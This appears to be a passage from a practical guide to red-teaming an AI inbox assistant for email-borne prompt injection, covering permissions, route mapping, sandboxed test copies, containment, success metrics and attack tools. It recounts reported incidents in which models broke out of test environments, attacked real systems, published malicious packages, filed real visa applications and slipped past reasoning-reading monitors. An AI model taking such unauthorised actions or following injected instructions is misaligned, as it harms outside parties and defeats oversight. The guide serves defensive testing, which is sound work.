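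The company that runs the inbox assistant can approve an attack on its own software, but it can't give permission on behalf of the mail provider, the model's developer or a stranger who might receive a message by mistake. The test plan should name each outside service, what the test will send to it and who agreed. If a service's terms forbid such tests, or nobody answers the request for permission, the team should use a simulated version or leave that service out.

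*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* covers only models whose licences allow attacks, plus one commercial model that the team had authority to test. The team asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no response and did not test them, accepting that the results would cover fewer products.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and any limits. In a hijacking test, however, the assistant should keep its normal instructions, because if the team adds a rule such as "never email strangers", it is no longer testing the product that customers use. The team's own limits belong in the network settings, in the permissions of the test accounts, and in the instructions for the human testers and any AI model that helps them attack.

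### A map of what the assistant can reach

Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon Web Services customers, recommends that organisations catalogue an AI system's "non-human identities", meaning the accounts and keys that software uses to log in to other software. He would also have them map the system's data flows, including its RAG sources, and decide in advance which parts they could isolate without stopping the business. His advice is about responding to incidents, but a red team needs the same facts. For the inbox assistant, the map might start like this:

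| Part | Who can put text there | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone with the address | Read and search |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | Read |
| Company files | Employees | Read and search |
| Memory | The assistant, from anything it has read | Read and write, including in later sessions |
| Outgoing mail | The assistant | Send to any address, if the approval step allows it |

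The team can then trace the routes from places where outsiders can write to places where data can leave. The shortest route runs from the inbox to outgoing mail. A longer one starts with a calendar invitation, passes through the assistant's memory and reaches outgoing mail in a later session. People who think of the product as an email summariser could easily miss the longer route.

The list of keys also matters for safety. If one key gives access to both the test calendar and the real one, the team doesn't yet have a separate copy.

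### A copy with nothing real in it

The copy should use the same model version, standing instructions, tools and approval settings as the real assistant, because changing any of them could change the result. The accounts and data should be invented. The calendar might contain five fictional meetings with unusual names, so the team can recognise them wherever they turn up. The email address used for the stranger should belong to the team.

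CAISI took similar care in its hijacking tests, where the agent worked with simulated tools. When the attacker's task was to run a program, the agent had a Linux system inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) that stood in for the user's computer. CAISI could therefore test, without risking a real machine, whether the agent would run the program.

The mailbox also needs plenty of ordinary email, because in real use a hostile message has to compete with it for retrieval. A few messages should contain legitimate requests from colleagues, or the team won't notice if a defence makes the assistant ignore all requests.

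### Why the plan needs containment

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered 141,006 test runs. The company then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts and published an assessment of four incidents in September.

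All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company. A Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. No prompt stated which systems were in scope.

| Model | What happened outside the exercise |
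|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and later stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

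The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions. A team therefore can't count on outsiders to report that a test has left the test environment.

In its July report, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been given false information about their surroundings. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had acted recklessly. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

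Under either explanation, the precaution is a closed network, which protects outsiders whether the agent is mistaken or reckless. Mentioning a simulation in the prompt does not protect anyone.

An email assistant is a much milder case than a model ordered to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A case from October is closer to office work. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a Claude model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

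In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic rates this and several similar cases as significantly less severe than the four intrusions, with minimal effect on the world. The company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

The form shows a weakness that a team can check for in an afternoon. Before planting any email, the team should switch off each simulated service in turn, ask the assistant for its usual summary and see which services it tries to reach. If the simulated calendar is off, the assistant should get an error message and be unable to reach a real one.

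Internet access can be dangerous even when testers grant it deliberately rather than through misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and the model took unauthorised actions online. Some tests need a connection, if only to reach a model that runs on its developer's servers, and those tests need limits on what may pass through the connection.

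Practitioners also need an alarm that responds to the system's actions. When Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. For the inbox assistant, a simple alarm on any message to an address outside the test would be more useful than a second AI model that assesses the assistant's explanations.

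### The October practices

NIST, NSA and CISA arrange their ten practices in five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the practices the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

Several of the agencies' recommendations scale down well to an office product. They recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, running it on single-use infrastructure, and limiting it to a short list of permitted network addresses behind a monitored gateway. For the inbox assistant, that could mean a mail server that accepts messages but never delivers them, a fresh copy of it for each run, and the model developer's address as the only permitted outside address. The agencies also want a way to shut an agent down quickly,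 and drills to practise using it. They tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up often.

A team that borrows the agencies' incident procedures has to add hijacking to them, because the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directed. The definition doesn't cover the assistant sending out the calendar because of the stranger's email, but it could cover the assistant looking for the real mailbox because the fake one is slow.

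Hijacking still counts as an incident under other federal standards. The document quotes NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers unauthorised threats to the confidentiality of information and so would include the theft of calendar data. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announces a report that covers attacks on AI systems and unintended actions by AI systems together. The bulletin also lists an update of NIST's general incident guidelines as future work.

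The team's plan should have a heading for each kind of event, because the first hour of work depends on what happened. After a hijacking, someone has to find the hostile message and remove it from every mailbox that received it. After an uninstructed action, there is no such message, so the team has to look at the agent's permissions and the model.

### A one-page test record

The team should fill in the record below before the first run, so that nobody can adjust the definition of success after seeing the results. The numbers are invented for the example.

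| Entry | Plan for the inbox assistant |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a stranger's email make the assistant send the user's calendar outside the company? |
| System | Versions of the model, standing instructions and tools; permissions; approval settings |
| Permission | Name and date for the company, the mail provider and the model's developer |
| Attacker | A stranger who can send one email, has never used the assistant and gets no feedback |
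| User's request | A summary of the morning's email, in three ordinary wordings |
| Planted email | File number only; the text stays in a restricted folder |
| Test data | One invented user, 200 ordinary emails, five fictional meetings |
| Containment | Mail server that delivers nothing; one permitted outside address; alarm on any other; name of the person who can stop the test |
| One attempt | One planted email and one user request, followed until the assistant finishes |
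| Runs | 100 with the planted email and 100 without it, each in a fresh copy; 20 more with a second session to test memory |
| Steps to log | Email enters the model's input; assistant requests the calendar; assistant asks to send it; message reaches the stranger's test address |
| Attacker's success | Calendar details reach the test address |
| Reported separately | Requests that the approval step blocked; runs in which the assistant warned the user |
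| Ordinary work | Summary mentions every urgent message and invents none |
| Stop at once if | Anything reaches a real person or system |
| Repeat after | A change of model, instructions, tools, permissions or document sources, and in any case every three months |

The log should record the exact text given to the model, every tool request with its details, the result of each permission check and the final reply, all with timestamps.

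Suppose that in the 100 runs with the planted email, the assistant requests the calendar 12 times and asks to send it nine times. The approval step blocks seven of those nine requests, and two messages arrive. The attack success rate is 2%, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The other counts are at least as useful, because they show that the model follows the planted instructions fairly often and that the approval step blocks most of its attempts to send the calendar.

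The 100 runs without the planted email are the baseline. If the assistant writes 95 good summaries in those runs before the team adds a defence and only 60 afterwards, the defence has broken the product, even if no attacks succeed. If the calendar leaves the mailbox during these runs, the team has found a fault that the stranger didn't cause.

### Judging the whole sequence of actions

A record of steps also lets testers score attacks that fail. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that testers lose information when they look only at whether the attacker succeeded, because an attack may move an agent most of the way towards harm and then stall.

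Zhu and Yang's method starts with a reference path, a list of the tool requests that would carry out the attacker's task. For the calendar, the path might be to open the calendar, copy the meetings, address a message and send it. The tester then measures how far along the path the agent got. If one planted email never gets the agent past the first step and another regularly gets it to the third, both have a success rate of zero, but the second deserves attention first. Because an agent can also reach the same harm by another route, Zhu and Yang still define success as completion of the attacker's task.

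They built an automated red teamer that uses this measure of progress as feedback, and tested it on AgentDojo. In the simulated Slack workspace, it succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best competing automated method. Like the stranger, it had one chance to place text in something the agent would read and no control after that. But it had access to the reference path, as a company's own red team would.

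Zhu and Yang also used the dangerous sequences to build a monitor that intervenes when an agent starts to follow a similar one. Attack success fell to 0.0% against their own red teamer and to near zero against the other methods they tried, while the agents could still do their ordinary work. The 0.0% is weaker evidence than the near-zero results because the monitor had learned from that red teamer's attacks. A team that builds such a monitor should test it with attacks from a different source.

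Some of the less capable agents in the study seemed safe, possibly because of the same "security by incompetence" seen in WASP. Zhu and Yang recommend comparing agents on risk and ordinary usefulness together, which is another reason to include the clean runs.

### What to tell the people who attack

Two teams can test the same assistant and get different results because their instructions differ. In November 2026, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reported how large this effect can be. The researchers reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, examples and time limits.

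They then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. One AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The researchers removed faulty responses and analysed the remaining 20,812.

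| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example of it | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without worked examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without a definition of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Changing the kind of harm also typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a more advanced commercial model as the attacker and as the target.

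The evidence is stronger for the rows on kind of harm and level of detail, which the researchers assigned, than for the rows on examples and definitions, which came with the original five sets of instructions. Those sets differ in other ways, so the seven-point gap for examples may have another cause. All the measured factors together, including the choice of model, explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. The experiment tested for harmful replies and did not involve agents that read hostile documents, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to the results of an inbox test.

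The practical advice holds despite these limits. A report should include or at least describe the instructions given to the attackers, because a test in which they were told only to steal calendar data is poor evidence about whether they could delete mail. A small team could also split its effort between two sets of instructions, one that names the calendar as the goal and one that asks for any action the user wouldn't want. The scoring rule still has to define harm, even if the attackers' instructions don't.

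### What the tools can and can't do

PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming software, has the most detailed public review of any tool for this purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) compared it with the requirements in the alliance's own agent guide.

PyRIT is good at sending many prompts, adapting them over several turns, scoring the replies and keeping a log. It can run automatically whenever a developer updates a model. The reviewers put its coverage of these core activities at 95% or more, but its coverage of checks on what an agent does, rather than what it writes, at 40%. These percentages look more like expert judgement than measurement. The gap exists because PyRIT can evaluate what a model writes about using a tool but can't detect whether the tool ran. It also doesn't track an agent's internal state or test several agents together.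 It can hold a long conversation but has no built-in way to detect drift in an agent's behaviour during a long task.

Using PyRIT alone on the inbox assistant would therefore repeat the chatbot tester's mistake. The review's sample memory test has the same limit because it consists of typed claims about supposed earlier events and writes nothing to a real memory.

A team can fill part of the gap by testing its own copy of the system. PyRIT runs the conversations, and after each one a short script checks the fake mail server for messages to the stranger's address. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that connecting PyRIT to agents or AI browsers is an extra step that can take considerable engineering. It also considers the tool hard for beginners, who still have to choose the goals, the attacking model and the scoring model.

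Newer products are meant to remove that work. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent from their company, Dreadnode, that takes a goal in plain English, then chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report. They say this cuts weeks of work to hours. Other common tools, such as NVIDIA's Garak and Promptfoo, require operators to set up the tests and interpret the output files themselves. Dreadnode's demonstration had a success rate of about 85% at getting harmful replies from Meta's Llama Scout model. A buyer who wants to test an inbox assistant should instead ask for a demonstration in which the hostile text arrives by email and the score depends on tool calls.

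Automated attackers also differ in how much access and computing they need. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, report that programs that train an attacking model often need tens of thousands of queries to the target. Their system reuses lessons from earlier tests and needs around ten queries per test case. During preparation it has to observe each step a practice agent takes, but in the final test it needs only the target's final output and a reliable signal of whether the attack worked.

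On AgentDojo it succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced both. There were only 30 cases, so the 40% represents 12 successes, and the true rate could lie between about 23% and 59%. The low number of queries is the more useful finding for a small team, because it puts adaptive testing within an ordinary budget. The test environment has to provide the signal of success, so the team needs the fake mail server and its logs here too.

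An AI attacker is an agent that could act outside the agreed scope of the test. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems as red teamers only where such actions couldn't harm critical systems. The attacker should therefore run behind the same network limits as the assistant.

### Testing again after a repair

Success rates alone are a poor guide to whether a repair worked. In the example above, the attack succeeded in two of 100 runs. If the repair did nothing and the true rate stayed at 2%, another 100 runs would still show no successes about 13% of the time. The earlier steps of the attack provide clearer evidence. The assistant requested the calendar in 12 of the first 100 runs, and if that rate hadn't changed, the chance of seeing no requests in the next 100 would be about three in a million.

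The team should also rerun the clean tasks, then try new attacks alongside the saved emails and web pages. Anthropic has added tests based on its four incidents, and found that two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of one simulated version, versus roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company concedes that its earlier tests did not cover the problem, because none combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. After any surprise, a team should identify the combination of conditions its tests left out and add it, along with the incident itself.

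### What a small team can do, and what needs the developer

Two or three people who run their own inbox assistant can do everything in the one-page record. They need test accounts, a mail server that delivers nothing, a way to restore the copy after each run, and someone who can write short scripts. The computing need not be expensive, since the main attacking model in the study of instructions was small enough to run on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. If time is short, the team should test the shortest route on its map to the most harmful outcome, and run the clean tasks even if that means trying fewer attacks.

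A company that rents a finished assistant has less access to the system. It can plant an email in a test account, make an ordinary request and watch the outgoing mail and network traffic. It may not be able to see what text reached the model or which requests a filter blocked. Before signing a contract, it should ask the supplier for permission to test, a log of tool calls, a list of the documents retrieved for each answer, and notice of every model change.

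Some of the work requires the model's developer. Only someone with access to the model's internal computations can examine them for signs that its stated reasons are incomplete, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Outsiders usually can't switch off a closed product's built-in safeguards to see how much of its resistance to attack comes from the model, or retrain the model when it fails. They also lack the computing to train the largest automated attackers. Wang and colleagues estimate that training one of these, GPT-Red, takes about as much computing as fine-tuning a leading model.

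A small team that finds a serious weakness in the model should report it privately to the developer, with the test record, the logs and the success rate over repeated runs. Meanwhile, the team can protect its own users by removing the assistant's permission to send mail or making the approval step stricter, and then rerun the test.
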